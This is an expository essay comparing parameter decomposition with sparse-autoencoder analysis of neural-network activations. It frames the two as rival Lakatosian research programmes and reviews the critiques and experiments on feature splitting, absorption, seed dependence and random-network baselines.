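# Parameter decomposition and sparse dictionaries of activations as rival research programmes

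## What is being decomposed, and how Lakatos compared research programmes

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Developers design the training process but not the computation it produces, so researchers have to work backwards from the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does, then test the proposal. A bad choice of parts undermines both later steps, and researchers disagree about what the parts are.

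Activation-based decomposition, the dominant approach, breaks up a network's activations, the numbers it computes on a particular input. Its best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder. Parameter decomposition, which dates from January 2025, breaks up the weights, the numbers that are set in training and then stay the same for every input. Its developers turned to the weights because they doubted that parts found in activations show how the network computes anything. The question is whether the two approaches are rival research programmes in the philosopher Imre Lakatos's sense and, if so, what evidence would favour one over the other.

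### Weights and activations

A simple layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W to get y = Wx, and passes y through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

```
W = | 2  1 |
    | 1  2 |
```

The four entries of W are weights, also called parameters, and they stay the same for every input. The activations are the values of x, y and ReLU(y), which change with the input. If x = (1, 1), then y = (3, 3) and the ReLU changes nothing. If x = (1, −1), then y = (1, −1) and the layer outputs (1, 0).

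A researcher who records activations over a million inputs gets a cloud of a million points, whose shape depends on which inputs she chose. The four weights don't depend on that choice, but she can't learn from them which inputs the network receives in practice. Language models stack many such layers and alternate them with attention layers, which move information between positions in a text.

The parts that the architecture supplies, such as single neurons (one entry of ReLU(y) each), mostly don't work as units of study. Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers found single neurons to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Attention heads, the separate units inside an attention layer, turned out no better. Both families of methods start from this problem.

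### Writing a matrix as a sum of simple pieces

A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. The row measures how much of one particular direction the input contains, and the column fixes what goes into the output in proportion to that amount. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices. For the layer above, one such sum is:

```
| 2  1 |     | 1.5  1.5 |     |  0.5  -0.5 |
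| 1  2 |  =  | 1.5  1.5 |  +  | -0.5   0.5 |
                  A                 B
```

A is the column (1.5, 1.5) times the row (1, 1). It adds the two inputs and writes 1.5 times the sum to both outputs. B is the column (0.5, −0.5) times the row (1, −1). It subtracts the second input from the first, then writes half the difference to the first output and minus half to the second.

On the input (1, 1), B contributes nothing, so deleting it doesn't change the output. The same is true of A on (1, −1), but on (1, 0) deleting either piece changes the output. Deleting all or part of a piece to see whether the output changes is called ablation. Parameter decomposition looks for a set of pieces that add up to the network's weights, such that on any one input most of the pieces can be ablated without changing the output.

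Unfortunately the sum is not unique. The same W also splits by rows:

```
| 2  1 |     | 2  1 |     | 0  0 |
| 1  2 |  =  | 0  0 |  +  | 1  2 |
```

Which split uses fewer pieces per input depends on the inputs, even when the weights are the same. If the layer receives only multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), splitting it into A and B is better, because each input requires only one of them, whereas (1, 1) requires both rows. If it receives only (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the outputs are (3, 0) and (0, 3), so each input requires only one row but both A and B. Parameter decomposition therefore has to use data as well, even though the weights it decomposes are fixed. A 2 × 2 matrix can also be a sum of five rank-one matrices, or fifty, and a method that allows more than two pieces needs a rule for choosing among the possible splits.

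### Superposition

The basic unit in activation-based work is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. For example, a feature might be that the text is in French or that it mentions a dog. When several features are present, the activation vector h is a weighted sum of their directions, h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction.

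A layer with n activations can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network represents more than n features by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, so reading along one direction also picks up some of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory, much of which goes back to toy models that Elhage and colleagues built in 2022.

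For example, three features can fit into two dimensions if their directions are spaced evenly around a circle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Taking the dot product of h with a feature's direction and applying a ReLU reads that feature back.

| Features present, each at strength 1 | h | Raw readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
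| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the readings are exact, because the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are present, each is read at half strength. When three are present, they cancel out and the information is lost. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are sparse enough that two are rarely present together.

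The nonlinearity matters as much as the sparsity. For two sparse features that share a single dimension, Shi and colleagues report that a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. They also distinguish storing features from computing with them. For some families of logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute every task than a layer needs to store the answers. This distinction bears on the rivalry because weights compute the results that activations hold.

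A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. Rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes makes every neuron polysemantic, even though the directions remain perpendicular.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

In a trained network nobody knows the features in advance, so a method has to estimate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, auxiliary network that researchers train for this purpose on recorded activations. Write a for an activation vector from the network under study. The autoencoder has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

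```
encoder:   z = ReLU(E a + b)
decoder:   â = D z + c
loss:      ‖a − â‖² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)
```

The encoder turns a into a much longer list z, perhaps sixteen thousand entries for a layer with a thousand activations. The columns of D are directions that make up the dictionary, and the decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up those directions in the amounts given by z. The first term of the loss, the reconstruction error, is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors. The second is a sparsity penalty on every nonzero entry of z, and λ sets its strength. Researchers have to hold the columns of D to a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making z sparser, by shrinking z and stretching D to match. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z.

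For example, the rows of E and the columns of D could be the three directions from the table, with b and c set to zero. When only the first feature is present, z = (1, 0, 0), the rebuilt vector is exact, and the loss is λ. When the first two are present, z = (0.5, 0.5, 0), the rebuilt vector is half as long as it should be, and the loss is 0.25 + λ. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise the average loss over millions of recorded vectors. Researchers hope that the resulting dictionary directions are the network's own features.

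A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input vector, so it describes what is present at one point in the network but not how the next layer uses it. A transcoder keeps the encoder, the decoder and the penalty, but is trained to produce a layer's output from that layer's input x. If y now stands for the full output of the layer, the reconstruction error becomes ‖y − ŷ‖², where ŷ = Dz + c and z = ReLU(Ex + b). The trained transcoder can replace the layer, and each dictionary entry links something in the layer's input to something in its output.

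Each entry in a cross-layer transcoder reads the input of one layer and writes to the output of that layer and every later one, so the reconstruction of the fifth layer's output sums contributions from entries at the first five layers. If a network only carries a feature forward, one entry can represent it across those layers, whereas ordinary transcoders would need a copy at each layer. But a cross-layer transcoder for a twelve-layer network needs 78 decoders (one for every pair of a reading layer and a layer at or after it), compared with twelve for ordinary transcoders.

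In all of these methods, the dictionary belongs to the auxiliary network. The transcoder's E and D are not pieces of W and don't add up to it. Parameter decomposition differs because its pieces add up to the original weights, or very nearly.

### Description length

Both families have to choose among many possible sets of parts, and one way to choose is the principle of minimum description length. It says that the best account of some data is the one that gives the shortest total message, counting both the account and whatever else a reader needs to recover the data. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very short description ("alternate 01, half a million times"), but a million coin tosses can't be described much more briefly than by listing them. For a decomposition, the message has to describe the parts once and then, for each input, name the parts in use. Naming one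 part out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so an input that uses twenty parts takes about 200 bits. With about a million parts, each name takes 20 bits. The larger set can shorten the message only if it brings the number of parts per input below ten, and the saving must also exceed the extra length needed to describe a million parts. Sparsity alone is therefore a poor guide, because a method can always use fewer parts per input by adding more parts to the set. In the small layer above, the shortest message uses A and B for one set of inputs and the rows for the other.

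### Lakatos on research programmes

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) was a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, where Karl Popper was at first his senior colleague. Popper had held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could prove it wrong, and that scientists should drop it when one does. Lakatos thought the history of science made this look absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun. If it does, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. Nobody managed to detect the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published. Popper's rule would have required astronomers to reject the theory in the meantime, but they accepted it long before the shift was detected.

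In his 1970 essay "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes", Lakatos proposed judging whole series of theories instead of single ones (in Lakatos and Musgrave, eds., *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*). A series forms a research programme when its theories share a hard core, a set of assumptions that the people working on it decline to give up. For Newton's followers, the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation.

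A hard core predicts very little by itself. Nobody can predict where Mars will be tonight from Newton's laws without also making assumptions about the masses and positions of the planets and about how telescopes and the atmosphere behave. These assumptions form the protective belt. A failed prediction implies only that some part of the core or the belt is false, without identifying which part. The programme's negative heuristic is the rule that researchers must attribute the failure to the belt.

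A research programme also has a positive heuristic, a rough plan for developing the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed sun. This contradicted his own third law, so he let both bodies move round their common centre of gravity. He then moved on to several planets that did not attract one another, to planets with size, to spinning and wobbling planets, and finally to planets that did attract one another. Lakatos stressed that observations prompted almost none of these steps. Newton knew his early models were false and knew roughly how he would replace them.

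If people may protect the core whatever happens, what keeps the whole business honest? Lakatos set a price on each repair:

- A change is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts some novel fact, one that earlier knowledge made improbable or even ruled out.
- It is empirically progressive if observation also confirms some of the new predictions.
- A programme whose changes do both is progressive. One whose changes fall short, typically because they only accommodate failures that everybody already knew about, is degenerating.

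Lakatos asked for confirmation only "every now and then". The encyclopedia's example of a novel fact is the return of Halley's comet when and where Newtonian mechanics predicted. Its example of degeneration, taken from Lakatos, is Marxism, whose defenders explained the rise in workers' living standards after it had happened.

Lakatos loosened his definition of novelty over time. Balmer's formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen was familiar long before Niels Bohr's theory of the atom implied it, so Bohr could be said to have predicted nothing new there. Lakatos answered that Balmer had described the lines, whereas Bohr had made a claim about energy levels inside the atom, and that this counted as a new fact once Bohr's programme had proved successful. His answer is reasonable, but it makes the test easier to pass and harder to apply, because proponents of a young programme can always restate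 an old result in their own vocabulary and claim credit for it.

### A programme that recovered

One of Lakatos's two extended examples is the chemist William Prout, who claimed in an anonymous 1815 paper that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers because every atom is a compound of hydrogen atoms. Measurements contradicted this claim; chlorine's atomic weight, for instance, came out at about 35.5. Prout's supporters kept the hard core and attributed the discrepancies to impurities in the samples, which committed them to overhauling how chemists purified substances. They improved on one established method after another, but the measured weights of some elements still weren't whole numbers.

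People drew opposite conclusions from the same record. Jean Stas decided in 1860 that the hypothesis had no foundation. Marignac replied at once that Stas's experiments were perfectly exact but that the methods might still be at fault. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were only averages, which was close to the truth. But the detailed theories of separation he built on this idea were false and predicted nothing new.

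The mistake was to assume, as everyone did, that chemical means can separate any two pure elements. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school dropped this assumption, and ordinary chlorine turned out to be a mixture of two kinds of atom, of weight close to 35 and 37, which behave alike in chemical reactions. A century after Prout's paper, his guess had become a cornerstone of atomic theory. Lakatos concluded that there had never been a rational reason to eliminate the programme. He also noted that it was rescued by a by-product of work in a distant field. He admitted in a footnote that this tidy account is partly his own invention. The real Prout denied that there were any anomalies and put chlorine's atomic weight at exactly 36.

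This is why, for Lakatos, no single experiment can immediately settle a rivalry. After a programme fails a test, its supporters can produce a new version that predicts more than the old one, with some of the extra predictions confirmed. Only if sustained effort fails to produce such a version do people look back and call the experiment crucial. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory did not explain, and they treated it as one unsolved puzzle among many. It became a refutation when Einstein's theory explained it better. In Lakatos's view, a rival gives an objective reason to reject a programme when it explains everything the old programme got right and also predicts further facts.

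Three qualifications matter when one of the rivals is young. First, Lakatos wanted new programmes protected for a while. The fair test is whether the newcomer would count as progressive if its established competitor did not exist. Second, rival programmes often begin with different subjects. Newton's early optics dealt with refraction and Huygens's with interference, and the two came into open conflict only as each expanded to cover the other's subject. Activations and weights could easily be another such case, and if so, a success for one method would not yet count against the other. Third, it is fairly easy to decide by experiment between successive versions of the same programme, so a newer method of parameter decomposition can defeat an older one without affecting the larger dispute.

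### Kuhn's paradigms and Feyerabend's objection

Thomas Kuhn's better-known account gives each mature science a single ruling paradigm. Scientists solve puzzles inside it until a crisis breaks out, and a new paradigm then takes over and brings its own standards of success with it. Lakatos accepted that scientists hold on to theories in the face of anomalies. He denied that one framework usually rules alone: monopolies are rare and short, and he thought that the sooner competition starts, the better. He also read Kuhn as leaving no common standard by which to compare the old paradigm with the new, which would turn a scientific revolution into a matter of crowd psychology. That is an opponent's summary, but the contrast is useful. On Lakatos's account two programmes can run side by side for decades, and there is something to compare them by, namely the new facts that each has predicted. (Lee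 Sharkey, one of the developers of parameter decomposition, has used Kuhn's terms in arguing for it.)

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend sharply criticised his standards in the same 1970 volume, edited by Lakatos and Musgrave. The standards apply only in hindsight, and a programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance, as Prout's was. Feyerabend argued that this reduces the standards to a "verbal ornament". They are empty without a limit on how long to wait, because nobody knows when to apply them, and arbitrary with one, because someone who may wait ten years can always ask why not eleven.

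Lakatos had anticipated a similar objection. His 1970 essay raises the suspicion that so much tolerance means that anything goes, and dismisses it on the grounds that scientists routinely compare versions within a programme and that a better rival gives them an objective reason to switch. Neither point settles when to switch. He came closer to an answer in 1971, in "History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions", where he conceded that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, so long as she is honest about its record and the risk she is taking. This concedes most of Feyerabend's point. Lakatos's methodology can still be used to judge which programme has so far predicted more new facts, but not to decide which one a researcher should spend the next five years on.

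## Objections to sparse dictionaries of activations, 2023 to January 2025

In 2023 two groups, one at the AI company Anthropic and one that included Lee Sharkey, showed that sparse autoencoders trained on language models find many directions that people can interpret. Researchers soon found that larger dictionaries broke features into fragments, and that some entries stayed inactive on inputs that plainly fitted their descriptions. They usually responded by building better autoencoders. On 8 January 2025 Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in a post titled "Activation space interpretability may be doomed" that the problem was more fundamental. They claimed that methods which explain each layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations rather than features of the model.

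Features of the activations are directions that help describe the statistical pattern in the recorded activations. One precise definition is the set of directions that gives the shortest description of them. Features of the model are the ones the network uses in its computations. To define these precisely, Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest drawing a graph with a node for every feature and an edge wherever an earlier feature helps compute a later one. The features of the model are then the set that gives the simplest graph for the whole network, meaning the one with the fewest edges. Their post gives four kinds of case in which the features of the activations and the features of the model differ.

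The post's criticism officially excludes transcoders, which use both the input and the output of a layer. But when a commenter objected that at least two of the four problems also apply to transcoders, the authors agreed. They considered transcoders a step in the right direction but thought the basic versions had similar faults.

### Structure in the data that the network does not use

Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and only computes x + y. If every pair in its data lies on a spiral, the activations that hold x and y will trace that spiral, even though it makes no difference to what the network does. A sparse autoencoder trained on those activations will learn dictionary entries for different stretches of the spiral. A researcher could describe every entry correctly without learning anything about the network.

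Real data contains far more regularities than a network of limited size can exploit. Activations are transformations of that data, so the unused regularities can remain in them. Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that fully explaining the activations might be harder than fully explaining the network. They also report that the features their autoencoders find depend heavily on the dataset used to train them, which is a problem if the aim is to study a fixed network.

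Several commenters replied that researchers can settle whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature while the network runs and checking whether the output changes as expected. One cited Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic amplified a single dictionary entry and its model began turning every conversation to the Golden Gate Bridge. He granted that such interventions can only test features already found, but thought a reliable test would help researchers search for better methods.

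This is a fair reply, but the check is weaker than it looks. In the spiral example, an entry that covers the stretch around (3, 4) carries both numbers, so ablating it changes the output from 7 to 0, even though the network ignores the spiral. The paper raised a related difficulty in telling a true feature from a direction that merely lies close to one. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Ablating a direction whose cosine similarity to the true one is 0.8 removes 64% of what a later layer reads along the true direction. A large effect therefore shows that an entry overlaps with something the network uses, but not that the entry is the right unit.

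### A dictionary that differs from the network's own

Even where the network does use some structure in its activations, it may divide that structure differently from the autoencoder. The post gives a hypothetical example in which activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions. An autoencoder with 500 entries can approximate the curve well by giving each entry a tiny segment. The network might instead use 100 directions that are coarser along most of the curve and much finer in the few places where later computation needs precision. Only that later computation determines which places those are, so an autoencoder trained only on the activations cannot find them.

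Chughtai and Bushnaq did find a set of this kind in GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 language model. When they trained autoencoders on the activations entering its first layer, many entries covered segments of the curve that encodes each word's position in the text. They warn that this case is easy because the curve has few dimensions and anyone who knows the architecture can guess that it exists.

### Red squares, blue circles

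The third problem concerns combinations. Suppose that a layer represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and that later layers read colour and shape separately. The network's features are then red, blue, square and circle. To put numbers on the example, let the first activation be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second 1 for square and −1 for circle. A red square is (1, 1). Two dictionaries of four entries describe all four objects exactly:

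| Dictionary | Directions | Active entries for a red square | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored: red, blue, square, circle | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 2, each at strength 1 | 2λ |
| Composed: one entry for each kind of object | (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71) | 1, at strength 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the composed dictionary. Raising λ, the penalty's weight, widens the gap. A version that keeps only the largest entry cannot use the factored dictionary.

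But the sparser dictionary need not be the one the network uses. Suppose two networks differ only in the weights of the next layer. In the first, a next-layer neuron computes ReLU(x₁), which is 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones, so the network uses the feature "red". In the second, a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 for red squares and 0 for everything else, so the network uses "red square". The activations of the layer below are the same four points in both networks, so an autoencoder trained on them gives the same dictionary for both and must be wrong about at least one.

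One commenter thought that a researcher could in principle notice from the activations alone that the four points split into colour and shape. The reply was that this is true, but that noticing the split doesn't reveal whether the network uses it.

Sparsity can also favour separate features over combinations. If three colours and three shapes are present at once and every pairing activates its own entry, the composed dictionary has nine active entries, while the factored one has six. Chughtai and Bushnaq raised this kind of case themselves, to correct the impression that autoencoders find only composed features. A well-tuned autoencoder would learn the factored dictionary here, but that dictionary could still be wrong, because the network might use the combinations if they made some later computation easier.

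In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) built data from two pairs of features, with one feature from each pair present in every input, and trained a tiny network to store it in two dimensions. Autoencoders trained on those two dimensions mostly learned combinations of features instead of the individual features, whatever the learning rate or sparsity penalty. They often still did so when three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature.

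Commenters on that study objected that the test was unfair, because the data varied most along the diagonals, which made them its natural directions, and nothing in the autoencoder's training data indicated which directions the experimenters had in mind. One of the experimenters largely agreed. This objection explains the result without any fault in the autoencoder, but it relies on Chughtai and Bushnaq's premise that the activations don't contain the information needed to choose the intended directions.

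Counting active entries can also understate what a dictionary represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* examines a small transformer that copies pairs of items in order. The network represents order through the relative strengths of other features, without a separate feature for it. Autoencoders trained on the network learned entries whose values, not just whether they were active, corresponded to different orderings. A sparse dictionary can therefore preserve some compositional structure that a list of active entries would omit, at least in a toy model.

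### Artefacts of approximating a function

A network often needs several neurons to compute one quantity. Take a layer with three neurons that approximates x² for x between 0 and 3:

```
h₁ = ReLU(x)     h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)     h₃ = ReLU(x − 2)
output = h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃
```

The output equals x² at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and is slightly too high between those values (2.5 instead of 2.25 at x = 1.5). The next layer uses only the component of the three activations along (1, 2, 2), so moving them in a perpendicular direction, such as (2, −1, 0), has no effect downstream. But as x goes from 1 to 3, the activations pass through (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), and these points don't show that (1, 2, 2) is the direction that matters. An autoencoder will find directions that describe the activations' path, but probably not the one that represents x².

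With a single function, a researcher can look at the output weights. The post therefore scales the example up to a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions in superposition, each using ten neurons. Each function occupies a ten-dimensional region of the activation space, the regions overlap, and perhaps only one direction in each matters to later layers. An autoencoder would split these regions into many directions. These directions might look quite interpretable, since each would be active on inputs related to some function, but their effects on the next layer would be hard to separate.

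Commenters proposed two remedies. The first uses gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each activation changes slightly. In the small example the gradient is (1, 2, 2) for every x, so it gives the direction that can't be found from the activations alone. The second keeps the extra entries. They would still be active when the network uses x², and a transcoder could find x² in the computation that follows. The authors thought a basic transcoder would have difficulty, because it would have to combine many entries, but would probably succeed. Both remedies add information about how the network uses its activations, as the post recommends.

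### Splitting, absorption and the search for basic units

The four problems are thought experiments, but experimental results give some reason to think that they also arise in practice.

Feature splitting, in which one dictionary entry becomes several in a larger dictionary, was the earliest sign of a problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts a case that Bricken and colleagues described in 2023, in which an entry for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) split into three, for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Splitting is harmless if the narrower entries are just finer divisions of the same features, but it raises the question of whether dictionaries approach a final list of entries as they grow.

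Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of features that can't be broken down further. To test for completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 entries, and added entries from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Adding an entry that had a close counterpart in the smaller dictionary made the reconstruction worse, because the same information was then counted twice. Most entries without a close counterpart improved it, evidently because they added information the smaller dictionary had missed. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no counterpart in the smallest at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and on inputs containing that phrase the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error rose by twice as much as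 the larger one's.

The same group trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large dictionary to test whether its entries divide further. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four to rebuild each direction. The direction for "Albert Einstein" split into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled entries in similarly sized dictionaries trained directly on the network. Large dictionaries thus seem to contain combinations of what smaller ones represent separately, as expected from the red-square example.

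How far this goes is less clear, since the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may not be composed of anything. The experiments covered two small models. Leask and colleagues concluded that no dictionary size is correct for every purpose, and advised researchers to try several. They were unsure whether canonical units exist at all. (Sharkey was one of the paper's authors.)

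Absorption is a more serious problem than splitting because it makes an entry's description false. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, on naming a word's first letter. One entry appeared to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words. On "short" it was inactive, and an entry for the word "short" was active instead. The second entry's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction was about a fifth of the main entry's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it supplied roughly the usual amount of the feature. Ablating it harmed the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other entry, but had no significant effect if the experimenters first removed the "starts with S" part from it.

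The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. The word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary with separate entries for "short" and "starts with S" uses two entries to represent it, whereas one that merges "starts with S" into the "short" entry uses one. If the two features have perpendicular directions of equal length, merging reduces the penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ, the same saving as for the red square. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in a toy model with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only in the presence of another, the entry for the more general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present.

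"A is for Absorption" (2024) reports absorption, where an entry fails to activate on some inputs that have its feature because a more specific entry activates instead. It found this in every language-model autoencoder it tested, including hundreds released by Google DeepMind, and more often in larger and sparser dictionaries. Its measure probably understates the problem because it misses cases where several entries share the absorbed feature. None of the autoencoders identified first letters as well as a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same activations with labelled examples. Someone using an entry to detect deceptive behaviour, for instance, would not know which inputs it misses. Tuning the size and sparsity reduced the problem but did not remove it.

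### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An autoencoder's weights start at random values set by a seed. If there is one true list of features and autoencoders find it, the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired the entries of the two dictionaries to maximise average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

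In Pythia 160M, a small open language model, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 entries. In the much larger Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 entries shared 30%. With nine autoencoders instead of two, about 35% of the entries in any one dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Unshared entries were harder to interpret on average, but some had precise meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the other dictionary had no similar entry.

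Agreement between dictionaries depends partly on the design of the autoencoder. Dictionaries trained with the penalty from the previous section agreed more closely than those that keep only the k largest entries, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% in common. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, also reported that their results were robust to a change of seed. A defender could therefore blame the disagreement on a particular design. But Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew, whereas it should rise if larger dictionaries come closer to the truth.

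Later work has made the seed objection look milder. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and measured how often each entry of one dictionary reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, but few entries were near it. Many recurred in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The model, dictionary size and matching rule all differ from those in the 2025 study, so the result doesn't show an improvement.

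The unstable entries mattered little. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Deleting thousands of entries at random would have confused rarity with unimportance, so Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four unstable entries for every stable one. Even so, removing the unstable entries did much less harm than removing the stable ones, both to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word prediction.

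They also found that the unstable entries of different runs lie in much the same region of activation space. Each run divides that region into different directions, much as a square's axes can be drawn along its sides or its diagonals. They cite Bhalla and colleagues, who argued in 2026 that a concept which needs several dimensions may have several equally valid dictionaries, so runs with different seeds should be expected to differ.

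This counters the charge that most of what autoencoders find is noise. It is a weaker reply to Chughtai and Bushnaq, because runs can agree on a dictionary that the network doesn't use. Every well-trained autoencoder would find the composed dictionary for the four coloured shapes, and it would still be the wrong one for a network that reads colour and shape separately. In the unstable region, the activations don't determine the choice of directions.

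### Autoencoders trained on random networks

A method that finds what a network has learned should find much less in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They scored the dictionary entries with a common automated procedure. A language model reads text on which an entry is active, writes a description of the entry, then uses it to judge whether marked words in other passages activate the entry. An entry scores well if these judgements are correct.

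In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores and several standard measures of reconstruction were similar for random and trained networks. A control that replaced each word's usual input vector with fresh random noise scored near chance, so the procedure did not give high scores to everything.

A likely explanation is that the interpretable structure comes from the text. Suppose the input is already a sparse sum of feature directions, x = Dz, where z has few nonzero entries. Multiplying by any matrix W, random or trained, gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the sparse list z, which an autoencoder can recover. Heap and colleagues showed with toy data that this mechanism is plausible and that random layers may also make their inputs look sparser, but they did not determine which effect dominates in real models. Either way, the finding resembles the first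 of Chughtai and Bushnaq's problems, except that here the network has no learned computation for the features to belong to.

Heap and colleagues maintain that autoencoders find more in trained networks than in random ones. Entries from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while entries from random networks mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. The scoring procedure did not detect that difference. The experiment shows that a high average score does not establish that an autoencoder has found learned computation. A good part of the evidence for sparse autoencoders before 2025 had relied on that inference.

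### The reply from usefulness, and the authors' rejoinder

Many of the post's critics accepted its examples but disputed the conclusions it drew from them. One argued that finding the right concepts at the wrong level of detail is not a serious problem. If a dictionary has entries for "red square" and "red circle" where the network uses "red", a researcher can add up the effects of the two entries to recover the effect of "red". The critic added that several levels of description may each be useful, and that any interpretation has to translate what the network does into human concepts, because the network doesn't work in them.

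The authors replied that the same defence would justify working with raw neurons. Neuron activations describe a layer perfectly, whereas an autoencoder always leaves some error. Every feature of the network is a combination of neurons, so the neurons also contain the right features, broken down differently. Researchers gave up on neurons because it is hard to reassemble the features from them. If reassembling them requires information about later computation, the authors said, then decomposing activations in isolation has failed.

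The critic replied, with good reason, that dictionary entries are closer than neurons to what people want to know. A researcher who sees "red square" learns that the network represents redness, which she would not learn from a list of neuron values. This critic doubted that autoencoders reliably deliver even that much, but thought it would be a remarkable achievement if they did. A composed dictionary is good enough for this side's purpose, which is to know which concepts are present, but the other side wants to know how the network computes its output, and for that a composed dictionary multiplies the connections to trace. With ten shapes, the single connection from "red" to whatever uses it becomes ten.

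Another commenter defended studying activations on safety grounds, arguing that someone could know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B but couldn't tell whether it was safe without knowing what A and B are. The same weights might be safe on one kind of input and dangerous on another. This is a strong argument against studying weights alone. It is a weaker argument against parameter decomposition, which also runs the network on data to decide which pieces belong together, but somebody still has to work out what each piece responds to. The same commenter doubted that either approach could reveal a concept that a network ought to have but lacks.

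A further objection was that none of this shows the standard strategy to be hopeless, because researchers could decompose each layer's activations first and then correct the result using what they learn about the connections between layers. The authors agreed that they had no conclusive argument, and said the title included "may be" for that reason. They claimed that researchers will very likely need information about how the network computes before they settle on a set of features.

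They saw three ways to supply it. Researchers could guess in advance how networks organise their computations, though the evidence for a good guess would have to come from the decompositions now in doubt. They could use activations or gradients from several layers at once, as transcoders and later redesigns do. Or they could decompose the weights directly into parts that each perform some piece of the computation, without finding features first. Few people had tried this, partly because networks have far more weights than activations, but the weights determine everything the network can do. Apollo Research was already working on this third approach.

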